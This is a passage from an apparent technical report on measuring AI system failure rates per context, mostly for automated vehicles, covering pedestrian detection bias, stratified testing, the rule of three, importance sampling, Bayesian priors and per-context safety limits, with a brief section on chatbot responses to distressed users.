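| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.988 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.335 | 0.195 to 0.577 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are more likely than human drivers to crash at dawn or dusk and when turning. That goes further than their data allow, because the study compares crashes with other crashes and has no record of the miles driven in each condition. Suppose two fleets have the same crash rate per mile in all conditions, but one drives 10% of its miles at dawn or dusk and the other 2%. The odds ratio is then

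$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.02/0.98} \approx 5.4,$$

although neither fleet is any worse at dusk. Controlling for the time of day should remove much of this effect. It also removes much of the contrast in light, since two crashes at the same hour differ in daylight mainly when they happen in different seasons.

A high odds ratio can even result from good driving in other conditions. If automated vehicles crashed as often as human drivers at dusk and 80% less often the rest of the time, the odds ratio for dusk would be 5.

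The numbers are also small. About 14 of the 548 crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, according to Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement. The share among human-driven vehicles was higher, at 4.89%, so the ratio of 5.25 appears only after matching and statistical adjustment. In the supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding call a direct comparison "still not viable" because the two kinds of vehicle have such different exposure. Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), adds that the statistical approach "blurs the specific problems" behind individual crashes.

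The study is a good reason to add dawn, dusk and turning to the list of candidates, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how often a vehicle will fail in those conditions. Estimating that rate requires both crash counts and mileage for the same condition, which is why results by hour of day, such as Waymo's, are valuable.

### People on the road

A context can also be a type of person the system meets. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the people in street photographs by apparent age and gender, then tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on the photographs. For skin tone, they used existing labels from one American dataset. The table gives the share of people the detectors missed, averaged over all eight.

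| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Across day and night combined, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children are smaller in the image, which probably explains much of the gap. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so the overall miss rate was about 24.3%, half a point above the rate for adults. Someone who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect a problem with children.

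The rows for men and women show why some conditions need to be checked in combination. By day, there was no real difference between men and women. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. When checked by gender alone, the average gap was 1.19 points, which was not significant.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found that lighter-skinned people were missed slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points, with no significant difference by day or at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested another detector on 1,000 images for each skin tone. The detector did better for lighter skin on one measure but showed no significant disparity on another. Darkness made detection worse for every skin tone. On this evidence, darkness and childhood belong on the list before skin tone,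 although skin tone takes little effort to check wherever labels exist.

These detectors are research models tested on single photographs. A vehicle sees a pedestrian in many successive frames and may also have radar or lidar, so a missed detection does not necessarily lead to a collision. The night-time figure for children is uncertain because the reported percentages imply a sample of only 71 children. Fog and snow were too rare in the photographs for Li and colleagues to analyse.

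### Users in acute distress

For a chatbot, the rare context is often a type of user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a service with 100 million weekly users, those percentages would be 150,000 and 70,000 people.

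The shares are smaller when counted by message. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same share of conversations contained such signs, a chatbot could fail in every one of those conversations and use only half of a budget of 0.001.

OpenAI also published test results for GPT-5, its default model at the time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's responses complied with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. On conversations about other severe mental health problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%.

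The remaining 9% and 8% come from much harder conversations than usual, so they are not the chatbot's failure rates in this context under ordinary use. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to produce bad responses, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For real traffic, OpenAI reports an estimated 65% fall in non-compliant responses, but not the rate before or after. An outsider therefore knows roughly how common the context is, but not how often the chatbot fails in it. What counts as a failure is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

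### How finely to divide

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle had used a single context for rain.

| Context | Trips per 100,000 | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 2,500 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Rainy night | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| **All rain** | **3,000** | **60** | **0.02** |

The combined rate of 0.02 is five times the daytime rate and a fifth of the night-time rate, so it is a poor estimate of either. A merged cell is an average, so it can hide a bad cell just as the overall budget can. Rainy nights make up a sixth of rainy trips, so a combined rate of 0.02 is compatible with a rainy-night rate as high as 6 × 0.02 = 0.12.

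Dividing trips by light alone would hide the problem even more. Dry and rainy nights together have 57 expected failures in 7,500 trips, a rate of 0.0076. The rate of 0.1 is visible only when trips are divided by both rain and darkness.

The operator could keep dividing the trips by street lighting, intensity of rain and type of road, but only 500 of the 100,000 trips take place on rainy nights. If one in 50 of those involved heavy rain on an unlit main road, that group would contain ten trips, and even a 10% failure rate would often produce no failures among them.

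American crash data show the same loss of information. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by carmakers and the US government, studied automatic emergency braking for rear-end collisions in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Across 115,223 relevant crashes of equipped vehicles, effectiveness varied with more than ten conditions, including light, weather and road surface. PARTS could no longer detect an effect for five of those conditions among the 8,375 crashes with at least a moderate injury, or for any of them among the 1,064 crashes with a fatal or serious injury. Rain and darkness may well still matter in serious crashes, but the sample was too small to show it.

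This also helps explain why findings on pedestrian braking seem to conflict. PARTS (2025) found that it reduced crashes by 9% overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%. It detected no difference between light conditions, whereas IIHS had found no benefit on dark roads. But PARTS had only about 4,200 relevant crashes of equipped vehicles and used a conservative test that can miss real differences. Its analysts say the effect may be the same in all conditions, or there may be too little data to tell. Their result therefore doesn't refute IIHS's, and the track tests in darkness make a real difference more likely.

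When a cell has too few trips to measure its risk but there is good reason to think it is dangerous, the operator can test those conditions deliberately instead of waiting for such trips to occur. Merging the cell with a neighbour makes sense only if the same mechanism causes failures in both. For example, heavy rain on an unlit road is a better match for fog at night than for light rain at noon, even though a weather record would group the two rainy cases.

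### Searching for failing subgroups

Software can search for combinations of conditions that nobody thought to check and in which failures are common. The simplest method starts with a table of the conditions and outcome of each test episode. An algorithm tries every way of splitting the episodes in two, by light, by speed limit and so on, and keeps the split that best separates failures from successes. It then splits each part again, until the parts become too small. The result is a decision tree, in which one branch might show 12 failures in 80 trips at night on wet roads with speed limits above 30 mph. If the conditions weren't recorded, another method groups images or conversations by similarity, using the numerical representations inside a neural network, and ranks the groups by failure rate. A person then has to work out what the members of a group have in common.

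Searching many subgroups for the one with the most failures will nearly always find one that looks unusually dangerous, even if all of them carry the same risk. Suppose a vehicle fails on 2% of trips whatever the conditions, and a search divides 10,000 test trips into 200 subgroups of 50. Each subgroup has one failure on average, but there is a 97% chance that at least one has four or more by luck alone (a failure rate of at least 8%). If the operator reports that subgroup, it will look at least four times as dangerous as the rest, even though its true failure rate is also 2%.

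One way to limit false alarms is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. PARTS uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted probability of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, when it estimates effects at different levels of a condition. With 200 subgroups and an accepted probability of 5%, the threshold for each subgroup would be 0.025%, and flagging one would take at least seven failures in 50 trips. A subgroup with a true failure rate of 8%, four times the normal rate, would reach seven failures only about one time in ten, so the correction would miss most real problems of this size.

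Collecting new test data avoids much of this trade-off. The operator uses the search only to make a short list of suspect subgroups, then runs new trips in those conditions and counts failures again. The failure rate of a subgroup that looked bad by chance will fall back to about 2%, while that of a subgroup with a real problem will stay near its true value. Because the new trips cover only a few subgroups, each can get many more than 50. Setting aside half of the original data before the search also works, but leaves fewer trips for both steps. Either way, the estimate in the safety case should come only from trips that were not used to choose the subgroup.

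Search is also limited to combinations that occur in the test data, so it cannot replace a hazard analysis that lists conditions the vehicle has not yet encountered.

### What the system can recognise in time

Some contexts are known before an episode starts. A vehicle can identify most rainy-night trips from a forecast and a clock, then drive more slowly or decline the trip. Others arise during the episode, such as glare on the road or a user who mentions suicide after an hour of ordinary conversation. The system can still respond, but only if it recognises the change. In the Tesla crashes, the software didn't do so in time to give the warning that drivers depended on.

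Recognising a rare context is hard because false alarms easily outnumber correct detections, as OpenAI points out for sensitive conversations. Suppose 50 in 100,000 conversations involve a suicidal user, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 45 conversations with a suicidal user and about 1,000 without one. The cautious response therefore has to be acceptable to people who don't need it. Mentioning a helpline may be acceptable to them, but ending the conversation is not.

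Other facts, such as the age of a pedestrian whom the cameras missed, become clear only afterwards, so they can't guide the vehicle's behaviour at the time. They are still useful for assessment and for choosing better sensors or training data. Sometimes an observable condition can stand in for them. For example, a vehicle that can't reliably detect children can slow down near schools. The severity of a crash should never define a context, because it is part of the outcome.

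The operator therefore needs to record both the context the system recognised and the actual context for each episode. Suppose the delivery vehicle declines every rainy-night trip that it recognises, but mistakes 50 of the 500 for dry-night trips. If one in ten of those 50 still fails, the vehicle's logs will show no failures on rainy nights and 12 in 7,050 trips on "dry nights", a rate of 0.0017 instead of 0.001. Weather records would show that the five extra failures happened on rainy nights.

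## Measuring the failure rate in each context

### What an ordinary test contains

Suppose the operator tests the delivery vehicle on 1,000 trips picked at random from the operational profile. About five of them will take place on rainy nights. A rainy-night failure happens on only about one trip in 2,000, so the probability of seeing none in the whole test is

$$(1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.61.$$

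In about 60% of such tests, the operator would see no failures in the worst context, rainy nights. Even if one of the five rainy-night trips does fail, the operator learns little about the failure rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. There is also a 43% chance that none of the 1,000 trips fails.

An operator who samples trips at random would need about 6,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rainy-night failure. If the operator tests only on rainy nights, 29 trips are enough, since the chance of seeing no failures is then $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$.

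### Stratified testing

In stratified testing, the operator decides how many episodes $n_x$ to run in each context, whatever that context's share of real trips. If $k_x$ of them fail, the estimated failure rate is $\hat q_x = k_x / n_x$. The operator reports this rate for each context and uses the profile to put the average back together:

$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}[C]} = \sum_x p_x\, \hat q_x .$$

If the operator split the same 1,000 trips evenly, with 250 in each of the four contexts, it could expect 25 failures on rainy nights and about one in the other three contexts combined. It could then estimate the rainy-night failure rate at between roughly 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to act on.

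The weights $p_x$ are needed to calculate the vehicle's average failure rate in deployment. About 26 of the 1,000 test trips would fail, a raw rate of 0.026. This is about 30 times the true average of 0.00085 because a quarter of the test trips took place on rainy nights, a much larger share than in deployment. The raw rate of a stratified test depends on the mix of conditions the operator chose, so it is not the vehicle's failure rate in deployment.

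The trips within a context still have to be typical of it. Testers who go out only in drizzle don't measure the failure rate in heavier rain. Trips on the same night also share the same rain and often the same streets, so they are not independent. In the extreme case where all trips on the same night succeed or fail together, 600 trips over ten nights provide no more information than ten trips, one on each night. It is better to spread the trips over many nights and places, even if that makes each one more expensive.

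### The rule of three

The failure rate is harder to estimate in a context where no test trip fails. The estimate is then zero, which isn't credible. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after $n$ patients without a complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$.

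The derivation takes two lines. If the true failure rate is $q$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-q)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than that, a failure-free test would have had less than a 5% chance. The approximation is good when $n$ is above about 30.

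Suppose the operator wants to show that the improved vehicle fails on at most 0.005 of rainy-night trips, or one in 200. Setting $3/n = 0.005$ gives $n = 600$, so the operator needs 600 rainy-night trips without a failure. If these trips occur at their natural rate of one in 200, collecting 600 would take about 120,000 trips. This would take a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day about 12 days of average weather, but customers and pedestrians would be exposed to any failures in the meantime.

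A test of the average reveals little about rare contexts. By the rule of three, the operator needs 3,000 failure-free trips from the ordinary profile to support the budget of 0.001 for the average. Only about 15 of those trips will be on rainy nights, and 15 failure-free trips are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

### A test that a good vehicle can pass

The 600-trip test rejects most vehicles that exceed the limit of 0.005, but it also rejects many that meet it. If a vehicle's true rainy-night failure rate is 0.004, the probability of 600 trips without a failure is $0.996^{600} \approx 0.09$, so the operator would reject it 91% of the time. Even a vehicle with a rate of 0.001, a fifth of the limit, passes only 55% of the time.

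A larger test that allows some failures does better. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.005 has at most about a 5% chance of passing each test in the table.

| Failures allowed | Rainy-night trips needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.001 | If it is 0.002 | If it is 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% | 43% | 11% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% | 62% | 13% |
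| 5 | 2,100 | 98% | 75% | 16% |
| 10 | 3,400 | over 99% | 92% | 20% |

A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.004 would need nearly 30,000 rainy-night trips to have an 80% chance of passing, because the test has to distinguish 0.004 from the limit of 0.005. That many trips isn't practical, so the engineers need to get the failure rate well below the limit before the operator starts the test.

The American military plans its reliability tests in the same way. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), calls the probability of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Its example compares two tests, each with a consumer's risk of 10%. The test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer's risk of 58%, while the one that allows five takes 18,550 miles and still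 has a producer's risk of 32%. DOT&E sets no default for either risk and asks each programme to justify its choice.

The operator has to set the number of trips and allowed failures in advance. Suppose the plan is 600 trips with no failures, but after a single failure the operator adds 350 trips and switches to the second row of the table. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.005 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it again. If the engineers change the software after a failure, the count should restart from zero, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect that context.

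### Many contexts at once

With 20 contexts, the operator might publish 20 upper limits, each at 95% confidence. Every limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

To have 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction again and divide the 5% error probability by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each context. Since $-\ln 0.0025 \approx 6$, the upper limit after $n$ failure-free episodes becomes about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. An upper limit of 0.005 in every context then requires 1,200 failure-free trips in each, or 24,000 in total.

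The operator needs the correction if it opens each context to service as soon as the vehicle passes there, because each unsafe context is then another chance for a mistake. If the vehicle enters service only after passing in all 20 contexts, the ordinary limit of $3/n$ is enough. A vehicle that is unsafe in one context would have to pass the test for that context, which happens at most 5% of the time.

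Requiring a pass in every context greatly increases the producer's risk. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.001 in every context would almost never pass 20 tests that each require 600 trips without a failure. With 2,100 trips and five allowed failures per context, it would pass all 20 about two times in three. With 3,400 trips and ten allowed failures per context, it would pass all 20 about 98% of the time, but the tests would take 68,000 trips in total.

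Adding the contexts' upper limits to get a limit for the average causes a different problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose four contexts are equally common and the vehicle completes 600 failure-free trips in each. Each limit is 0.005, so their weighted sum is also 0.005. But the vehicle has completed 2,400 failure-free trips in the same mix of conditions as its real work, so the rule of three gives 3/2,400 = 0.00125 for the average. The weighted sum is four times as high as it needs to be because it allows for bad luck in all four contexts at once.

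### Two ways to divide the test trips

Most operators can afford only a fixed number of test trips and have to decide where to use them. If the aim is the most precise estimate of the average, the best division is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The variance of the recombined average is

$$\sum_x \frac{p_x^2\, \sigma_x^2}{n_x}, \qquad \sigma_x = \sqrt{q_x(1-q_x)},$$

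where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of a single trip's cost in context $x$. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when $n_x$ is proportional to $p_x \sigma_x$. A context gets more trips if it is common or if its outcomes are hard to predict.

The table compares this with two other ways of dividing 2,400 trips. All three use the original vehicle, which has a rainy-night failure rate of 0.1.

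| | Natural frequency | Neyman allocation | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 2,160 | 1,695 | 600 |
| Dry night | 168 | 295 | 600 |
| Rainy day | 60 | 210 | 600 |
| Rainy night | 12 | 200 | 600 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.00058 | 0.00037 | 0.00053 |
| Lowest rainy-night limit the test could support | 22% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Neyman allocation assigns about 8% of the trips to rainy nights, 17 times their natural share, and cuts the standard error of the average by more than a third. But 200 trips on rainy nights are too few to support a limit of 0.005 there, even if none fails. To support a limit in a context, the number of trips should depend on that limit, not on the context's share of the profile. If all four contexts have a limit of 0.005, each needs at least 600 trips.

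Neyman allocation also requires the operator to know the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. An operator who wrongly assumed a rainy-night rate of 0.001 would assign only 23 of the 2,400 trips to rainy nights. A small pilot test in every context reduces this danger. The operator can also set a minimum number of trips per context and use Neyman allocation for the rest.

Running equal numbers of trips in each context also has a weakness, because it gives a loose limit on the average. With no failures in any context, the upper limit on the average is about the largest value of $3p_x/n_x$, which for 600 dry-day trips is 3 × 0.9 / 600 = 0.0045, more than four times the budget of 0.001. To support both that budget and a limit of 0.005 in each context, the operator would need 2,700 trips on dry days and 600 in each of the other three contexts, all without a failure. The total of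 4,500 is only 50% more than the 3,000 needed for the average alone.

### Making dangerous events more common in simulation

Stratified testing fixes the context but leaves what happens during the episode to chance, so even on a rainy night, most trips involve no close encounter. Importance sampling deals with this by making dangerous events more common in a simulator and then giving each resulting failure less weight.

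Suppose a reckless driver cuts in front of the vehicle on one lap of a test route in 10,000, and a simulator raises this to one lap in ten. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. If 3,500 simulated laps include 350 cut-ins and 70 resulting crashes, the estimated probability of such a crash is

$$\frac{70 \times 1/1{,}000}{3{,}500} = 0.00002 \text{ per lap}.$$

At the natural frequency, 3,500 laps would probably include no cut-ins at all.

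Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, developed a full version of this for Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles. They first build a model of ordinary traffic, which gives the probability $P(u \mid s)$ that surrounding drivers take actions $u$ in traffic situation $s$. At each time step, the simulator multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash. It then increases the probability of dangerous manoeuvres for the vehicle with the highest total, while all the others drive normally. If $q(u \mid s)$ is the altered probability, the weight of a lap is

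$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

with one factor for each time step $k$. The estimated crash rate is the average of $W$ over all laps, counting laps without a crash as zero. These weights keep the estimate unbiased with respect to the traffic model, provided that the simulator never rules out an event that could lead to a crash.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu et al., 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on a simulated route with junctions and roundabouts. After about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. A delivery vehicle with that rate would crash on about 0.6% of two-mile trips, six times the budget of 0.001.

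The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in on one lap in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more laps won't correct it. Liu and colleagues therefore give simulated drivers a probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crashes resembles the mix in police records. Their simulated human traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan data. They had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

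Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, think the necessary data on human driving will often be too expensive or incomplete. They propose measuring the proportion of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, without estimating how likely each scenario is. They show that for very safe vehicles this measure ranks systems in about the same order as crash rates do. But an operator can't compare that proportion with a cost budget, because the comparison requires a probability of failure.

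The Mcity figure also applies to only one part of the operational profile. The simulated conditions were daytime with sunny or cloudy weather, and the test bypassed the vehicle's perception software by giving the system the true positions of all other road users. The test can therefore reveal bad decisions, such as failing to slow down for a driver who barges into a roundabout, but not perception failures, such as the cameras missing a pedestrian in the rain. The simulator would have to reproduce how wet roads and headlights affect the sensors, and how people drive in those conditions, to estimate a failure rate for rainy nights.

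A second Mcity test shows how much results can differ between contexts that look similar. Liu and colleagues tested 14 driving skills separately, in 783 cases of low, medium or high difficulty, and ran each case three times. Autoware.Universe never hit a pedestrian who crossed at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where they crossed elsewhere. These percentages are not failure rates for real traffic, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty and left out the easiest ones. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to the 150 collision-free runs at the crosswalk. The difference is still a clear reason to treat the two kinds of crossing as separate contexts.

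### Learning the profile and the failure rates separately

So far, the profile has been fixed and only the failure rates have been uncertain. In practice, an operator may be unsure of both. Bayesian assessment can handle this by starting with a probability distribution, called the prior, for each unknown quantity and updating it as data arrive.

Many Bayesian assessments of automated vehicles use a single unknown, the probability of an accident per mile, and treat all miles as alike. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this can make a vehicle look safer than it is. Popov instead estimates how often the vehicle drives in each condition and, from the miles driven there, the accident rate in that condition. The overall rate is the sum of these rates weighted by the frequencies of the conditions, as in the formula for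 the average cost, but here both the rates and the frequencies are uncertain.

Popov uses a Dirichlet distribution for the profile, which works like a tally of miles in each condition. For the five vehicles and five road conditions described earlier, the tally starts at 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so the worst condition has an expected share of 10%. The vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. This brings the worst condition's tally to 137 out of 600, or about 23%.

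| | Before | After 500 accident-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the worst condition | 10% | 23% |
| Expected accidents per 1,000 miles in the worst condition | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Expected accidents per 1,000 miles overall | 2.29 | 2.45 |
| Overall, if the profile had stayed the same | 2.29 | 1.95 |

The last two rows follow from Popov's figures. The expected accident rate falls in all five conditions, as it should after 500 miles without an accident. But the overall rate rises by 7%, because the data also suggest that the vehicles spend far more time in the worst condition than the assessor first thought.

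An assessment that uses a single rate can't reflect this change. In Popov's example, the assessor starts with 41% confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 accidents per 1,000 miles. After the accident-free miles, this confidence rises to 56% with a single rate but falls to 36% with the two-part model. Popov also tried conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that agrees with a few stated beliefs. It gave 54%, which is less conservative than the two-part model's result, because it also treats all miles as alike.

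The two-part model suits stratified testing only if the operator takes the profile from a source other than the test trips. In Popov's example, the miles count as evidence of where the vehicles drive. In a stratified test, the operator chooses how much to drive in each context, so if a quarter of the test trips take place on rainy nights, using them to update the profile would wrongly raise the estimated share of rainy nights. The operator should use test trips to update only the failure rates, and customer orders and weather records to update the profile. An operator who keeps the two separate can reuse the failure rates with new weights after moving to a wetter city, as long as rainy nights there are similar, and can continue updating both after release.

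Popov's invented accident rates are far higher than any acceptable vehicle would have. The examples show that the two methods can disagree, but not how much they would for a real fleet. With a large fleet and a stable, well-known profile, the disagreement could be small.

### Borrowing data from other contexts

Popov shows that a single-rate model implicitly makes the extreme assumption that a mile driven in one condition was also driven in every other, so a sunny motorway mile counts as evidence about rain at night. Popov's own model makes the opposite assumption, that results in one condition give no information about any other. This is also hard to defend, as Popov acknowledges, because the same software fault can cause accidents in several conditions.

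A compromise is partial pooling, in which each context's estimate combines its own data with the average across contexts. The fewer trips a context has, the more its estimate depends on the average. This usually reduces random error, but it can hide the very contexts that the operator is looking for. Suppose three of 30 rainy-night test trips fail, and the model treats the general failure rate of 0.001 as if it were worth 300 earlier rainy-night trips. The estimate is then

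$$\frac{3 + 300 \times 0.001}{30 + 300} = 0.01,$$

a tenth of the observed rate. After 600 trips and 60 failures, the same model would still give only 6.7%.

DOT&E warns against simply pooling data from different tests to calculate an average reliability. It recommends an analysis that accounts for the conditions of each test. Relevant earlier data can greatly reduce the testing needed. In DOT&E's example, a Bayesian test that allows one failure needs 2,940 miles instead of 7,780, with a producer's risk of 5% instead of 58%. But this reduction comes from the prior, so a prior based mostly on dry roads would shorten a rainy-night test without good reason.

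Priors that seem neutral can produce different limits, so the operator can't avoid the issue by choosing one. After 600 failure-free trips, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an upper 95% limit of 0.0050. The Jeffreys prior, also standard when little is known, gives 0.0032. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred, and recommends using all the available information instead.

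The same article warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions when people later use them as estimates. Suppose the vehicle has completed 30 failure-free trips in fog and has failed on 30 of 600 rainy-night trips. The upper limit is about 10% for fog and 7% for rainy nights. An operator who ranked the contexts by these limits would work on fog first, although the vehicle has failed only on rainy nights. The vehicle needs to be improved for rainy nights and tested more in fog.

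As with merging cells, a prior for a rare context should come from conditions with the same likely causes of failure. Rainy-day and dry-night results are both relevant to rainy nights, but neither covers the problems that arise only when rain and darkness combine. The operator should publish the number of trips and failures in each context next to any pooled estimate, so readers can see how much a low estimate depends on trips in other conditions.

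## Setting a limit for each context

An operator who has measured the failure rate in every context still has to decide which rates are acceptable. The average budget helps little, since it allows a failure rate of up to 20% on rainy nights. A per-context limit $d_x$ requires the failure rate in context $x$ to satisfy $q_x \le d_x$. The operator can choose these limits in several ways.

### One limit for every context

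The simplest rule uses the same number everywhere:

$$q_x \le c \quad \text{for every context } x.$$

Setting a limit for each context protects customers equally in all conditions, and the operator doesn't need to know the operational profile to apply it. It also limits the average, because an average can't be higher than the highest rate in it.

Choosing $c$ is difficult. If the operator reuses the budget of 0.001, the delivery vehicle exceeds the limit on rainy days as well as rainy nights, and each context needs 3,000 test trips without a failure. The vehicle meets a limit of 0.005 on rainy days, but that limit would also let the failure rate on dry days rise to 25 times its present level. The average failure rate could then reach five times the old budget.

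The rule also becomes stricter as the operator divides contexts more finely. Even an excellent driver will often fail when a child runs out from behind a parked van, so no vehicle would pass if that counted as a context. Contexts should therefore describe the conditions of a trip and exclude sudden events during it.

### Limits relative to a human driver

Some conditions are harder for any driver. An operator can allow for this by comparing the vehicle with the human driver or older system that it replaces:

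$$q_x \le r\,h_x,$$

where $h_x$ is the failure rate of that driver or system in the same context and $r$ is at most 1. Customers are then no worse off in any condition than they were before. The limit is loose wherever people drive badly, however. If human couriers fail on 2% of rainy-night trips, the vehicle may do so too.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, recommend comparing a self-driving car's loss rate with the human rate in the same operational design domain instead of the national average. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

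The human driver in the comparison should also have an equivalent vehicle. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car safer and automated driving then cancels part of that gain. They cite an analysis of one driver assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off. The cars still did much better than the average American vehicle, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

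The main obstacle is a lack of data. American drivers have about one death per 74 million miles, so by the rule of three a vehicle would need about 222 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Showing this within a context that makes up 1% of the vehicle's miles and has an average human death rate would take about 22 billion miles in total. Comparisons within a context therefore have to rely on less serious crashes. Few sources give both crashes and miles driven by humans for the same condition, though some do by hour of the day.

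### Limits by severity or by who bears the risk

A cost of 0 or 1 treats a scraped kerb and an injured cyclist alike. The operator can instead set a separate limit for each level of severity $s$:

$$\Pr(\text{failure of severity } s \mid x) \le c_s,$$

with lower limits for worse outcomes. This puts the strictest requirement on the failures that matter most, but those are also the hardest to measure. To support a limit of one serious injury in 100,000 trips, the operator would need 300,000 trips without one in every context.

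Limits can also protect particular groups of people. If $v_g$ is the rate at which the vehicle harms members of group $g$, and $b_g$ is the rate for human drivers in comparable conditions, the rule is $v_g \le b_g$ for every group. Koopman and Widen report that a 2020 European Commission ethics report recommends this for every category of road user, even when total harm falls. They quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the vehicles break the limit for pedestrians.

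Someone has to choose the groups, and Koopman and Widen suggest many candidates, including road workers, cyclists, children and people with impaired mobility. Each group adds a rate to measure. Trips are also a poor measure of exposure for people outside the vehicle, since a vehicle may pass hundreds of pedestrians on one trip and none on the next.

### A ceiling beside the average budget

A two-part rule keeps the average budget and adds a ceiling in every context:

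$$\sum_x p_x q_x \le d \quad \text{and} \quad q_x \le c \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad c > d.$$

The budget $d$ limits the total number of failures and the ceiling $c$ how far they can concentrate in one context. Together they limit the failure rate in context $x$ to the smaller of $c$ and $d/p_x$, where $p_x$ is the context's share of trips. The ceiling is the tighter limit when $p_x < d/c$. With a budget of 0.001 and a ceiling of 0.005, it is tighter in every context with less than 20% of trips.

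| Context | Actual failure rate | Highest rate allowed by the budget alone | Highest rate allowed by the two-part rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | Pass |
| Dry night | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.005 | Pass |
| Rainy day | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.005 | Pass |
| Rainy night | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | **Fail** |

The delivery vehicle's average failure rate of 0.00085 still meets the average budget, but its rate on rainy nights is 20 times the ceiling. If the engineers cut that rate to the ceiling of 0.005, expected failures per 100,000 trips would fall from 85 to about 38. If the vehicle declined all rainy-night trips, they would fall to 35.

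These results assume the rates are known exactly. In practice, rainy days would probably fail a 600-trip test too, because 0.004 is so close to the ceiling.

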